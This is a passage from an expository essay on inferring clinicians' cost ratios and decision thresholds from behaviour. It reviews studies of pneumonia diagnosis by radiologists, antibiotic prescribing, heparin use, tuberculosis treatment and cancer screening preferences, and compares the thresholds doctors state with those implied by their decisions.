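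The radiologist on call usually reads the next X-ray, so who reads it depends mostly on when the patient arrives. Chan and colleagues compared radiologists at the same unit, adjusting for the hour, the day of the week and the month. They checked whether the assignment was close to random using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist was one who diagnosed often. Small imbalances remained, so they repeated the main analysis in 44 units where they found no difference in patients' ages between radiologists.

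They counted a case as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and ten days after the X-ray. This works because untreated pneumonia usually produces clear symptoms. There is no similar way to count needless diagnoses, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient who has taken antibiotics ever had pneumonia.

After the adjustments, a patient's chance of a diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of a missed case was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th.

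If radiologists differed only in their cut-offs, they would all rank the patients in the same order, and some would go further down the list. Each extra diagnosis would either catch a case that a stricter colleague missed or add a false positive, so a hundred extra diagnoses would reduce the number of missed cases by between zero and a hundred. But Chan and colleagues found that a hundred extra diagnoses were associated with 29 more missed cases, and with 34 more in the 44 units with the best evidence of random assignment.

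The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Another estimation method gives only 8 extra missed cases per hundred diagnoses, or 6 in the 44 units. But the relationship was positive in 73 of the 104 units when the researchers analysed each one separately, and it stayed positive with all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics they tried as controls. It also held among veterans who got most of their care from the Veterans Health Administration, whose later diagnoses are more likely to appear in the records. If assignment was nearly random, the radiologists who diagnosed most often must have been less accurate on average.

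### From two rates to a cost ratio

To estimate each radiologist's cost ratio, Chan and colleagues needed a model of how radiologists decide. It has four parts:

1. Each patient has a hidden severity, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Patients whose severity is above 1.635 have pneumonia. This is 5.1% of those at risk.
2. The radiologist sees only a signal, which represents an overall impression of the X-ray and follows the same distribution. The correlation between the signal and the severity, α, measures the radiologist's skill. A value of 1 means perfect accuracy and a value of 0 means that the signal is worthless.
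3. A needless diagnosis costs 1 and a missed case costs R, the cost ratio.
4. The radiologist knows α and diagnoses every patient whose signal is above the cut-off that minimises the expected cost.

For a patient with signal w, the severity has mean αw and variance 1 − α². At the best cut-off, the probability of pneumonia equals the decision threshold, 1/(1 + R). Solving for the signal gives

w* = [1.635 − √(1 − α²) × z] / α

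where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability R/(1 + R). For R = 6.71, z is 1.13. Radiologist A, with α = 0.93, therefore has a cut-off of 1.31, which 9.5% of signals exceed. Radiologist B, with α = 0.76, has a cut-off of 1.19, which 11.8% exceed. Among radiologists with very little skill the pattern reverses. One who learned nothing from an X-ray would put every patient's risk at 5.1%, below the 13% threshold, and would diagnose nobody. With this cost ratio, the reversal begins when α falls below about 0.72, which is lower than the skill of most radiologists in the study.

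Chan and colleagues then estimated each radiologist's α and R from the data. Because assignment is nearly random, about the same share of every radiologist's patients has pneumonia. That share, together with a radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate, gives the true and false positive rates, and so a point on the ROC graph. In this model, each value of α produces a different curve, and the curves never cross between their end points, so only one passes through the radiologist's point. That curve identifies α, and its slope at the point gives R. The researchers also assumed that skill and cost ratios each follow a smooth distribution across radiologists, which makes the estimates more precise for those with few cases.

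This step first requires two corrections. The first is for chest X-rays that doctors order for other reasons, such as a broken rib, and from which no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia. Chan and colleagues used a prediction algorithm to put this share at 33.6%. The second is for patients who develop pneumonia soon after the first visit. Chan and colleagues estimated that this happened to 2.6% of at-risk patients who were undiagnosed and free of pneumonia at that visit. Because recorded misses are also rare, this small percentage implies that about 70% of them were new illnesses that no radiologist could have seen.

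### Which assumptions matter most

The finding that radiologists differ in skill requires only near-random assignment and a reasonable measure of missed cases. If one radiologist both diagnoses more cases and misses more cases than another, different cut-offs alone cannot explain it. Estimating the cost ratio requires much more, because the ratio depends on the slope of a curve and the data show only one point on that curve.

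The inferred cost ratio depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For a radiologist with the average error rates in the study, about 39% of diagnosed patients have pneumonia, compared with 1.1% of those left undiagnosed. Without further assumptions, the threshold could lie anywhere between these two figures, and the cost ratio anywhere between 1.6 and 89. The model narrows this range to a single number by assuming normal distributions. In a later version of the paper, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) accordingly describe skill and preferences as only "partially identified" by such data. They note that one could find more points on a radiologist's curve by observing the same radiologist when the cost of a diagnosis changes but their skill does not.

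The model also assumes that radiologists know how accurate they are. A radiologist who overestimates their skill will choose the wrong cut-off, and this mistake will appear in the model as an unusual cost ratio. Chan and colleagues show that if every radiologist had a ratio of 6.71, mistaken beliefs about skill could account for most of the apparent differences in values.

The researchers also assume that all missed pneumonias are equally bad. In an appendix, they let missing a severe case be worse, and prove that less skilled radiologists would then appear to have higher ratios even if everyone had the same values. This is because an X-ray that looks borderline to a less skilled radiologist is more likely to be a severe case. The estimated ratios tend to be slightly higher among less skilled radiologists, but the link is weak. The correlation estimated within the model was −0.06, with a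 standard error of 0.17.

### What the radiologists' decisions imply

The average cost ratio was 6.71, which corresponds to a decision threshold of 13%. The 10th percentile was 5.60 (a threshold of 15%) and the 90th percentile was 7.91 (11%). This range is narrower than in the vignette study of glaucoma specialists, where the middle two thirds had ratios between about 2 and 9.

The average is much less certain than this range suggests. Its standard error is 1.69, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 10, corresponding to thresholds from 23% down to 9%. In the 44 units with the best evidence of random assignment, the average ratio was 13.0 and the threshold 7%. That estimate is even less precise, with one standard error either way covering ratios from about 7 to 24, so it does not clearly contradict the main result. When the researchers counted missed cases only among patients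 likely to need hospital admission, the average ratio was 9.7. All these estimates imply that radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as considerably worse than a needless diagnosis, but they do not settle whether the threshold is nearer 7% or 13%.

Skill varied more. The correlation between signal and severity averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Putting these percentiles into the model's formulas shows how the two kinds of difference affect patients:

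| Skill (α) | Cost ratio | Patients diagnosed | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 6.71 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.76 | 6.71 | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.855 | 5.60 | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.855 | 7.91 | 12.0% | 0.9% |

Low skill and a high cost ratio (the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm) raise the diagnosis rate by similar amounts. But low skill triples the number of missed cases, while a higher ratio slightly reduces it.

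In simulations by Chan and colleagues, giving all radiologists the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same cost ratio instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. These percentages refer to standard deviations, so they do not add up to 100. With equal skill, differences in cost ratios alone would still produce 61% of the original spread in diagnosis rates. Values therefore substantially affect how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, but have very little effect on how many cases they miss.

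Skill and values may not be entirely separate. More skilled radiologists tended to be older, to read a larger share of chest X-rays and to spend longer on each report, which suggests that effort is part of skill. A radiologist who worries more about errors may look longer and so become more accurate, and that concern would appear as skill in the model. The estimated ratio also partly reflects the emergency physician who ordered the X-ray, because that physician takes part in the diagnosis. Chan and colleagues use "preferences" to cover outside incentives as well as personal values.

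### Why uniform diagnosis rates could do harm

A hospital could reasonably ask all its doctors to diagnose at the same rate if they differed only in their values, but this can do harm when they differ in skill. If the hospital told Radiologist B to diagnose 95 patients in every 1,000, as A does, B would make about 19.6 fewer needless diagnoses but miss about 3.3 more cases. Each missed case is as bad as 6.71 needless diagnoses, so the extra missed cases are as bad as 22.4 needless diagnoses, which outweighs the 19.6 avoided. B has good reason to diagnose more patients than A, because B is less able to tell patients with the disease from those without it.

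Chan and colleagues simulated a policy of this kind, choosing the best single cut-off on the signal for all radiologists. For every 1,000 people with pneumonia, needless diagnoses fell from 1,268 to 1,232 and missed cases rose from 194 to 200. The six extra missed cases slightly outweigh the 36 needless diagnoses avoided, but the net loss is much smaller than its standard error. The simulation suggests that uniform rates would achieve little, though it does not establish that they would be harmful. An official who assumed equal skill would wrongly expect a modest improvement.

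A different policy is to ask all radiologists to use the same cost ratio, so that each chooses the cut-off that suits their own skill. This closed 0.4% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. Training the least accurate quarter of radiologists up to the 25th percentile closed 5.9%. Combining the judgments of two radiologists closed 35%, but this assumes that their errors are independent, which is unlikely if they work in the same place. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, Gentzkow says that it often takes a lot of skill for a doctor not to treat or order tests.

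### Antibiotic prescribing in Denmark

The researchers who studied X-rays never learned which diagnoses were needless. Michael Ribers and Hannes Ullrich could count both kinds of error in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* because they had a laboratory result for every patient in their data. They studied suspected urinary tract infections in Danish general practice, where doctors decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic several days before the result arrives.

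Danish patients are registered with a local practice, so doctors do not see a random selection of them. Ribers and Ullrich therefore trained a machine learning model on patients' medical and social records to predict each test result, and used the predictions to adjust for differences between practices' patients. This adjustment works only if the predictions are equally reliable for all practices. For nearly all practices, a statistical test found no evidence of bias. The analysis covers only patients whose samples went to a laboratory, and some practices send samples more readily than others.

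For each practice, the researchers estimated two measures of skill and one of values. The first skill measure is how well doctors use information of the kind found in patients' records, which more than a third did not use at all. The second is how well they use what they learn in the consultation, such as symptoms and the results of rapid urine tests. The measure of values is the weight doctors give to the harm each prescription does to society by increasing antibiotic resistance. On average, doctors treated this harm as 0.56 times the benefit of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across doctors.

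If a prescription does this harm whether or not the patient is infected, it is worthwhile only when the probability of infection is above 56%, which implies a cost ratio of about 0.8. Doctors one standard deviation either side of the average would have thresholds of 43% and 69%, with ratios of 1.3 and 0.4. These Danish doctors therefore differed noticeably in values as well as in skill, and many considered a needless prescription worse than an untreated infection.

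Ribers and Ullrich then simulated two policies that would each cut prescriptions by 25.4%. One improves doctors' information by showing them the computer's prediction for each patient. The other makes doctors care more about resistance, for example through a tax on antibiotics.

| Policy | Prescriptions without an infection | Infections treated |
|---|---|---|
| Show doctors the predictions | −44.4% | −13.2% |
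| Increase the weight on resistance | −33.4% | −20.0% |

With better information, clinicians write fewer needless prescriptions and leave fewer infections untreated. A health service could not distinguish these two outcomes from the number of prescriptions alone.

### Estimating a ratio for each doctor

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, studied doctors who examine couples planning a pregnancy in a free national programme in China. The doctors judge whether a pregnancy would be risky, and the records later show the outcome. Among doctors with at least 300 cases, the false positive rate averaged 23.6% with a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points, and doctors ranged from warning almost everyone to warning almost no one.

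Feng and colleagues model each doctor as having a personal cut-off on the perceived probability of a bad outcome. In their model, those perceived probabilities can be wrong, so the cut-off alone is not enough to infer the cost ratio.

An analyst can also infer a doctor's cost ratio from an algorithm's ROC curve. If the doctor uses the same information as the algorithm and has true and false positive rates that fall exactly on the curve, the slope at that point gives the ratio. If the doctor falls below the curve, an analyst who knows only that the doctor sets the cut-off sensibly can still find a range. Suppose 5% of pregnancies end badly, and a doctor gives a warning in 40% of those and 24% of the others. The risk is then 8% among couples who receive a warning and 4% among those who do not. The doctor's threshold must lie between these figures, which puts the cost ratio between about 11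 and 24. This range is much narrower than the one for the average radiologist, because a doctor who sorts patients poorly creates two groups with similar risks.

Chance can make even this range unreliable. The typical doctor in the study had about 400 cases. At a risk of 5%, 20 of those would have bad outcomes, and the doctor in the example would have given a warning in eight of the 20. The 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate would run from 19% to 64%. Its lower end is below the doctor's false positive rate of 24%, so an analyst could not rule out that the doctor does no better than chance. Recovering a separate ratio for every doctor therefore takes far more cases than most doctors see, unless the analyst also uses data from other doctors, as Chan and colleagues did.

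Feng and colleagues mainly asked which doctors an algorithm should replace, a question that can be easier to answer. If the algorithm can catch more bad outcomes than a doctor without giving more false warnings, it is better whatever the doctor's cost ratio. Allowing for chance, they concluded that their algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. When they replaced only those doctors with it, the overall true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%.

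They also warn against judging doctors by their average performance. Suppose two equally skilled doctors work on the same ROC curve but weigh the errors differently. The strict one catches 40% of bad outcomes with a false positive rate of 5%, and the lenient one catches 90% with a false positive rate of 45%. On average, they catch 65% with a false positive rate of 25%. Because the curve lies above the straight line between their two points, either doctor could catch more than 65% at that false positive rate. An algorithm with the same skill would therefore appear to beat the doctors if it were compared with their average.

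## Do recovered thresholds match what clinicians and patients say they value?

Researchers can check a recovered threshold by asking the doctors to state their own. If the two agree, the recovered threshold is more likely to reflect what the doctors value. In the studies that allow a comparison, they are often far apart. Stated thresholds also change a great deal with the wording of the question, which makes them less reliable as a check.

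### Blood clots in hospital patients

Patients who spend days in a hospital bed can develop clots in their veins, which may be fatal if they reach the lungs. Small doses of heparin, a blood thinner, prevent about 46% of these clots but occasionally cause serious bleeding. Guidelines recommend such drugs only for patients at high risk, but don't give a threshold for high risk. Mittman and colleagues looked for that threshold at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals, using the records of 47,889 patients from 2017 to 2020 and a 2023 survey of 214 doctors.

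In the survey, the doctors gave a median of 5% as the probability of a clot they would consider high risk, and a median of 50 as the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to the treatment records and found the point where the probability of treatment was 50%. For comparison, they took two thresholds from a published decision model, one with monetary costs included and one without.

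| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answer on "high risk" | 5% | 19 |
| Doctors' answer on number of patients to treat | 4.3% | 22 |
| Treatment records (50% point) | 1.25% | 79 |
| Decision model, paying up to $100,000 per year of healthy life | 1.0% | 99 |
| Decision model, ignoring money | 0.3% | 332 |

As with statins, these ratios compare the net benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a clot with the burden of treating someone who would not.

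The 4.3% in the second row corrects the paper's figure of 5.4%. If treating 50 patients prevents one clot, treatment lowers each patient's risk by 2 percentage points. Since heparin prevents 46% of clots, the risk without it must be 2/0.46, or 4.3%. The paper's figure would be right for an efficacy of 37%, which a 2024 version of the study used, so the old result probably stayed in the text when the researchers updated the input. The corrected figure is still more than three times the recovered threshold of 1.25%. At that risk, doctors must treat 174 patients to prevent one clot, and the median doctor said they would accept no more than 50.

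The way the questions were asked may explain part of this gap. A doctor can think heparin worthwhile for a patient whose risk is not "high". The answer scale for the first question ran from 0% to 10%, and the median answer was the midpoint, 5%. The second question doesn't specify whether the 50 patients are those just above the cut-off or everyone who receives heparin. The published estimates imply that a hospital with a 1% threshold would treat about 90 patients per clot prevented overall, but 217 per clot prevented among patients right at the threshold. A doctor who answered 50 with the overall figure in mind would have a threshold between 1.5% and 5.4%.

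The recovered threshold of 1.25%, the risk at which half of patients would receive heparin, is also hard to reconcile with the actual treatment rate of 61%. About 74% of the patients had a risk below 1.25%. If treatment becomes more common as risk rises, fewer than half of those patients were treated. The overall rate then could not exceed 63% even if every patient above 1.25% was treated, and a smooth logistic curve would put it at around 50% or lower. The true 50% point was therefore probably lower than 1.25%, which would put the doctors' behaviour even further from their answers.

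It would also weaken the apparent agreement between behaviour and cost-effectiveness, which already depends on the price assigned to a year of healthy life in the model. Mittman and colleagues note that the Youden index gives a similar threshold, 0.9%, but the index produces a threshold close to the prevalence regardless of what anyone values, and about 1% of these patients had a clot.

### Stated numbers and individual doctors

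In the 2024 version, Mittman and colleagues checked whether each doctor's two answers agreed. They calculated almost identical group medians of 5% and 5.4%, but the correlation across individual doctors was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.09). Doctors who called a fairly low risk "high" were no more willing than their colleagues to treat many patients to prevent one clot. If both questions measured the same underlying value, even roughly, the answers should have been positively correlated, so at least one question must be a poor measure of that value.

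Kostopoulou and colleagues found a similar pattern among 200 British GPs who judged cases of possible bowel cancer. They then asked the GPs how many people without cancer it would be acceptable to refer for each cancer found. The median answer was 33, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.9%, almost exactly the 3% in the national guideline. But a GP's answer did not predict how readily that GP had referred the patients. The answers clustered at 20, 50 and the top of the scale, perhaps because the GPs were expressing a general attitude as a round number.

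Answers to a less exact question matched the GPs' referral decisions somewhat better. The GPs rated how bad each error was from 0 to 100, and those who saw a larger difference between a missed cancer and a needless referral were more likely to refer, but the effect was small. The median GP rated a missed cancer 65 points worse, and a difference of that size went with a shift of only a quarter of a step on the five-step referral scale.

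The recovered threshold may be no more stable. During the 2024 study, the hospitals required a risk calculator that labelled patients above 0.75% as high-risk. Doctors who used it gave heparin or a similar drug to 48% of their patients, while doctors who bypassed it did so for 76%. The recovered threshold was 0.55%, and treatment rates stopped rising above 0.75%. The calculator may therefore have helped create the recovered threshold. If so, anyone who used 0.55% to set a new tool would partly be copying the old one.

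The two versions also measure risk on different scales. A cut-off of 1.0% labelled 7% of patients as high-risk in the 2024 version and 30% in the 2026 version, which used different patients and a newer edition of the prediction model. The doctors' survey answers are on a third scale, their own sense of how common clots are. If they overestimate the odds of a clot about fourfold, a patient with a calculated risk of 1.25% seems to them to have a risk of 5%, and their decisions are consistent with their survey answers. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask the doctors to estimate the risk of particular patients.

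### Four ratios for tuberculosis

Stated values can conflict with each other. For *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014) interviewed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who may have tuberculosis despite a negative microscope test. They obtained the cost ratio in four ways.

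| Method | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians rate the harm of each error on a ten-point scale | 3 | 25% |
| Calculation from published rates of death and illness | 16 | 5.9% |
| Calculation from the physicians' own estimates of those rates | 33 | 2.9% |
| The same calculation, weighted by regret | 48 | 2.0% |

The researchers calculated the harm of an error by multiplying the chance of serious nonfatal harm by its severity relative to death, then adding the chance of death. The median physician thought that untreated tuberculosis kills 65% of patients and leaves 20% with an illness a quarter as bad as death. The harm per 100 missed cases is therefore 65 + 20 × 0.25, or the equivalent of 70 deaths. For treatment, the median estimates were 0.7% for death and 1.5% for side effects 60% as bad as death, or the equivalent of 1.6 deaths per 100 patients treated. Dividing 70 by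 1.6 gives about 44. The published figure of 33 is lower because it is the median of the individual physicians' ratios.

These physicians rated a missed case as three times as bad as a needless treatment (median ratings of 9 and 3), but their own estimates of the consequences implied a ratio about ten times as high. The rating scale could explain part of the gap. A physician who gave needless treatment a 1 could not express a ratio above 10 without going off the scale. The interviewers allowed physicians to do this, but Sreeramareddy and colleagues still expect this kind of scale to compress the answers.

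The physicians also misjudged some of the risks. They put the risk of dying from treatment at nearly eight times the published 0.09%, which should have made them more reluctant to treat. But they put the risk of other serious side effects at 1.5%, when published studies suggest 5.8%. With the published rates and the same severity weight, the expected harm of needless treatment is 0.09 + 5.8 × 0.6, or about 3.6, more than twice the 1.6 from the physicians' estimates. They therefore underestimated the overall harm of treatment, which helps to explain why their estimates gave a higher ratio than the published ones.

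de Rooij and colleagues describe an even wider gap in Rwanda, where 28 clinicians and public health specialists gave a median threshold of 52.5% when asked directly. That implies a cost ratio of 0.9, as if a needless treatment were slightly worse than a missed case. Their own estimates of death and illness gave a threshold of 2.8%, almost the same as the 2.7% from published data. Including the cost of treatment and regret raised it to 11.9%. These participants had a good idea of the separate risks, but the threshold they stated did not follow from them.

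That may be a mistake in combining the figures, or the calculation may leave out something they care about. De Rooij and colleagues favour the second explanation. Needless treatment burdens clinics that are short of staff and money, and a patient with a 5% chance of tuberculosis probably has some other illness, which the doctor should treat first. The published rates give a rough idea of how large these omitted harms would have to be. In that calculation, 100 missed cases are as bad as 59 deaths, and 100 needless treatments are as bad as 3.5 deaths. To justify a threshold of 25%, 100 needless treatments would have to be as bad as about 20 deaths, so the omitted harms would have to equal about 16. That is plausible only if many of the people treated needlessly have another dangerous illness and tuberculosis treatment delays its discovery.

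The direct question also doesn't specify how ill the patient is. In the written cases of Boyles and colleagues, the threshold was 3.4% for unstable inpatients and 79.6% for stable ones, so a physician who pictures a stable patient can reasonably give a high number.

Doctors may also be thinking about how many people they would have to treat. *Why Are Clinicians Reluctant to Apply Threshold Theory?* (Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi, 2010) describes training sessions in which doctors feared that halving the threshold would double the number of patients treated, many of them without the disease. This would be true if patients were spread evenly across probabilities, but after an accurate test, most have either a very low or a very high probability, and moving the threshold within the gap between those groups affects few people. But the fear is sometimes justified. At the Cleveland Clinic,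 where most patients' risks are close to the bottom of the scale, lowering the threshold from 5.4% to 1.5% raises the share of patients classified as high-risk from 3.4% to 19.3%.

### Regret, and harm done or allowed

A doctor can cause harm by giving a needless treatment or allow harm by withholding a necessary one. The threshold formula counts a death the same in both cases, but many people judge harm they cause more severely than equal harm they fail to prevent. A doctor who feels this way will want a higher probability of disease before treating.

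The heparin figures show how strong this feeling would have to be to explain the stated threshold. Mittman and colleagues estimate that treating all 40,106 eligible patients would cause 63 additional major bleeds, or 0.16% per patient. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the benefit, which is 46% of the clot risk, exceeds this harm when the clot risk is above 0.34%. That is close to the decision model's threshold of 0.3%. For this feeling alone to raise the threshold to 5%, a doctor would have to consider a bleed caused by heparin about 15 times as bad as a clot that heparin would have prevented. For a threshold of 1.25%, the bleed would have to seem about four times as bad.

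The evidence that doctors weigh the two kinds of harm in this way is mixed. De Rooij and colleagues write that clinicians treating tuberculosis consider it worse to cause harm than to allow it, and cite the South Asian interviews among their evidence. But the physicians in those interviews regretted deaths from failure to treat most. They gave these deaths a weight of 4, relative to 1 for a natural death, compared with 3 for a death from unjustified treatment and 1 for a death from justified treatment. Because regret increased the weight of both errors, it had little effect on their ratio. Multiplying 33 by 4/3 gives 44, close to the published 48.

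*How do physicians decide to treat* tested more directly whether regret affects decisions. Its 41 participants judged three cases of a suspected clot in the lung and three of a leukaemia that might return. The cases differed in the benefits and harms of treatment, and the instructions included the probability above which expected utility favoured treatment. Participants also rated how much they would regret withholding a necessary treatment and giving an unnecessary one. The ratio of these ratings determined each participant's regret threshold. A third model, dual processing, combined the expected-utility threshold with the regret ratings, on the theory that people decide partly by calculation and partly by intuition.

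The expected-utility model matched 68% of the 246 decisions, the regret model 76% and the combined model 85%. Expected utility favoured treatment in all six cases. Most participants chose treatment in four of them, but when the benefit was small relative to the harm, only 39% treated the suspected clot and 20% the leukaemia. The paper appears to have swapped two odds ratios, because its confidence intervals and counts fit 2.61 for the combined model against expected utility and 1.75 against regret.

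The researchers conclude that the participants were not just making arithmetic errors, since they had seen the recommended threshold and departed from it anyway. That seems right, but the combined model's success is less impressive than it looks because the model used each participant's own ratings, while the expected-utility model had no personal information. Participants also gave their ratings in the same session as their decisions, so they may have made the two consistent. If regret does influence treatment, whoever sets a threshold for a hospital has to decide whether a doctor's regret should count alongside the harm to the patient.

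### What patients are willing to trade

Patients bear the consequences of both errors, so another check is to ask them. In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in their benefits and harms, and researchers infer how participants trade one against the other. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The enhanced version found 95% of cancers instead of 85%, or one more cancer per 5,000 people screened. It also produced more and more false positives in successive questions, each leading to a needless colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel).

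The median patient accepted 4,250 additional false positives for one additional cancer detected, and the median professional accepted 1,250. The number at which someone is indifferent between the two scans is the cost of a missed cancer relative to a false positive. These ratios imply thresholds of 0.02% for patients and 0.08% for professionals, far below any in the studies of doctors' decisions. For polyps, growths that may become cancer, the ratios were 22 for patients and 6 for professionals.

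These ratios are hard to take literally. The researchers told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations to find a single cancer. That was also the highest ratio the experiment offered, and 38% of patients still preferred the enhanced scan at that ratio. Many participants may have reacted to the percentages instead of the numbers of people. Patients gave up 85 percentage points of specificity to find more cancers and 55 to find more polyps, but the ratios differ almost 200-fold, mainly because the experiment assumed that polyps were 125 times as common as cancer.

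Boone and colleagues compare their result with an American survey of 479 women's attitudes to mammograms. In the survey, 63% thought 500 or more false positives per life saved reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. Boone and colleagues describe this as women accepting 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer, but screening has to find several cancers to save one life, so the ratio per cancer found would be lower. Most of the women (62%) did not want to consider false positives when deciding about screening.

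The ratio is smaller when participants are offered fewer false positives per cancer detected. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European experiment in which over 60% of participants accepted a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about seven false positives per cancer. This ratio is a minimum, because those who accepted it might have accepted a higher one.

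More recent work separates the harms that earlier studies combined. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 British adults to choose between screening programmes described by their lifetime results. The fitted model implies that participants considered one false negative about as bad as 11 false positives, and one death about as bad as 140. The first ratio looks low because the experiment listed deaths separately, so it covers only the false reassurance and delay that a false negative causes. A ratio for a triage system would have to include the deaths caused by missed cases.

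The averages also combine very different attitudes. About two thirds of participants chose screening almost regardless of its benefits and harms, and the model predicts that most of them would accept a programme with harms and no benefits. Only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms, so the average ratio describes few participants. The stated preferences also predict behaviour poorly. They imply that between 9% and 50% of people would attend breast screening, but in England 70% do. Dennison and colleagues point out that real decisions also involve trust in the health service and the wish for reassurance, which the experiment left out.

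In *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, GPs gave missed cancers more weight relative to false alarms than the English public did, the reverse of what Boone and colleagues found. The study asked both groups about tests that look for several cancers at once. If the share of negative results that are correct fell from 99.9% to 96.0%, 40 in every 1,000 people with a negative result would have cancer instead of one. To accept this, the public wanted the share of positive results that are correct to rise by 12.5 percentage points, while GPs wanted a rise of 32.4 points.

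In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women heard that more sensitive AI software would cause more false alarms, and still wanted it set to find as many cancers as possible. Their answers support a high cost ratio but do not show whether it should be 20 or 2,000.

### Should a hospital trust behaviour or reflection?

One reason to infer thresholds from behaviour is that stated preferences are weak evidence. The Cleveland doctors gave unrelated answers to two versions of the same question, the GPs' stated number did not predict their referrals, and the tuberculosis ratios differed sixteenfold between methods. Treatment decisions also have real consequences, and the doctors who make them can consider harms that no questionnaire lists, as De Rooij and colleagues argue.

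But doctors' behaviour also reflects influences they might not defend. The treatment rate at the Cleveland Clinic was 76% or 48% depending on whether the doctor used a calculator, and the two groups' values probably didn't differ that much. People who reflect can notice such influences and correct for them. In the bowel scan experiment, about a third of the participants who at first would accept any number of false positives changed their minds after the researchers spelled out the harms. If the change was an improvement, their first choices were a poor guide to what they valued.

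People can reflect best on a threshold when they can see what it would do. Few doctors can have a considered view on whether 1% or 5% is the right level of risk for giving heparin, but they can compare the results. According to Mittman and colleagues, a threshold of 5.4% would mean treating 2% of eligible patients, with 17.4 clots and major bleeds per 1,000 patients. A threshold of 1.0% would mean treating 25%, with 15.9 events per 1,000. Treating everyone eligible would reduce that to 15.1, but about 1,000 more patients would be treated for each further event prevented. A doctor who chose among these options would also be stating a threshold, based on its consequences rather than on a sense of what counts as "high" risk.

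Boone and colleagues leave open the separate question of whose reflection should count. Professionals understand the tests better, while patients undergo them and pay for them as taxpayers or customers. In the experiment, the two groups' ratios differ by a factor of more than three.

Discussion can also move people further from the calculated threshold. In the group discussions that Keter and colleagues held, health workers raised their tuberculosis threshold for clinic patients by about ten percentage points, although calculations suggest a threshold of 2% to 3%. Either the calculations omit harms that the health workers considered important, or the health workers were mistaken and discussion did not correct them.

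## Could the recovered ratio reflect mistakes instead of values?

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic whenever she thinks the risk of a bacterial infection is at least 30%. By the threshold formula, her cost ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But her estimates are three times the true risk, so the patients she puts at 30% really have a risk of 10%. An analyst who compares her decisions with the true risks finds a threshold of 10% and infers a ratio of 9.

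More data would not reveal her error, because she treats exactly the patients whom an accurate colleague with a ratio of 9 would treat. This matters for software because a program with accurate risk estimates and a threshold of 10% would treat a patient whose risk is 20%, which the doctor would not want if she knew the true figure.

### How well do experts judge risk?

Clinicians often make errors this large when they estimate probabilities. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants four written cases. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, while published evidence suggests 3% to 9%. After a positive heart stress test, the median estimate was 70%, while the evidence suggests 2% to 11%. The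 median estimates in all four cases, including pneumonia and urinary tract infection, overstated the odds of disease at least tenfold.

If clinicians acted on these beliefs, an analyst using the true risks would infer cost ratios at least ten times too high. But clinicians may not base their decisions on the numbers they give when asked, so dividing every recovered ratio by ten would be a mistake. The GPs in De Alencastro's study usually put the probability of appendicitis in the wrong range but still made mostly sensible decisions.

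A second kind of error is adjusting the cut-off too little. In signal detection experiments, participants repeatedly decide whether a faint signal is present. When the experimenter changes how common the signal is, or how much each error costs, people tend to move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose someone has a cost ratio of 9 but moves the slope at the operating point only half as far from 1 as they should, on a logarithmic scale. If half of the cases are positive, the best slope is 1/9 and theirs is 1/3, which implies a ratio of 3. If only 1% are positive, the best slope is 11 and theirs is 3.3, which implies a ratio of 30.

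A failure to adjust fully to how rare severe injuries are could explain why the emergency physicians in Pennsylvania had an implied ratio of about 1.7 in the simulation, where severe injuries were common, and about 9 in practice, where they were rare. A physician with a constant ratio of 2.4 who moved the cut-off 60% as far as necessary would produce both figures, so the physicians may have cared equally about missed injuries in both settings.

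### Testing the wrong patients

The doctor who triples every risk still ranks her patients correctly, so her error is invisible. Mistakes that change the ranking are easier to find. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions to test for one. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from it. They also failed to test many patients at predictably high risk, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

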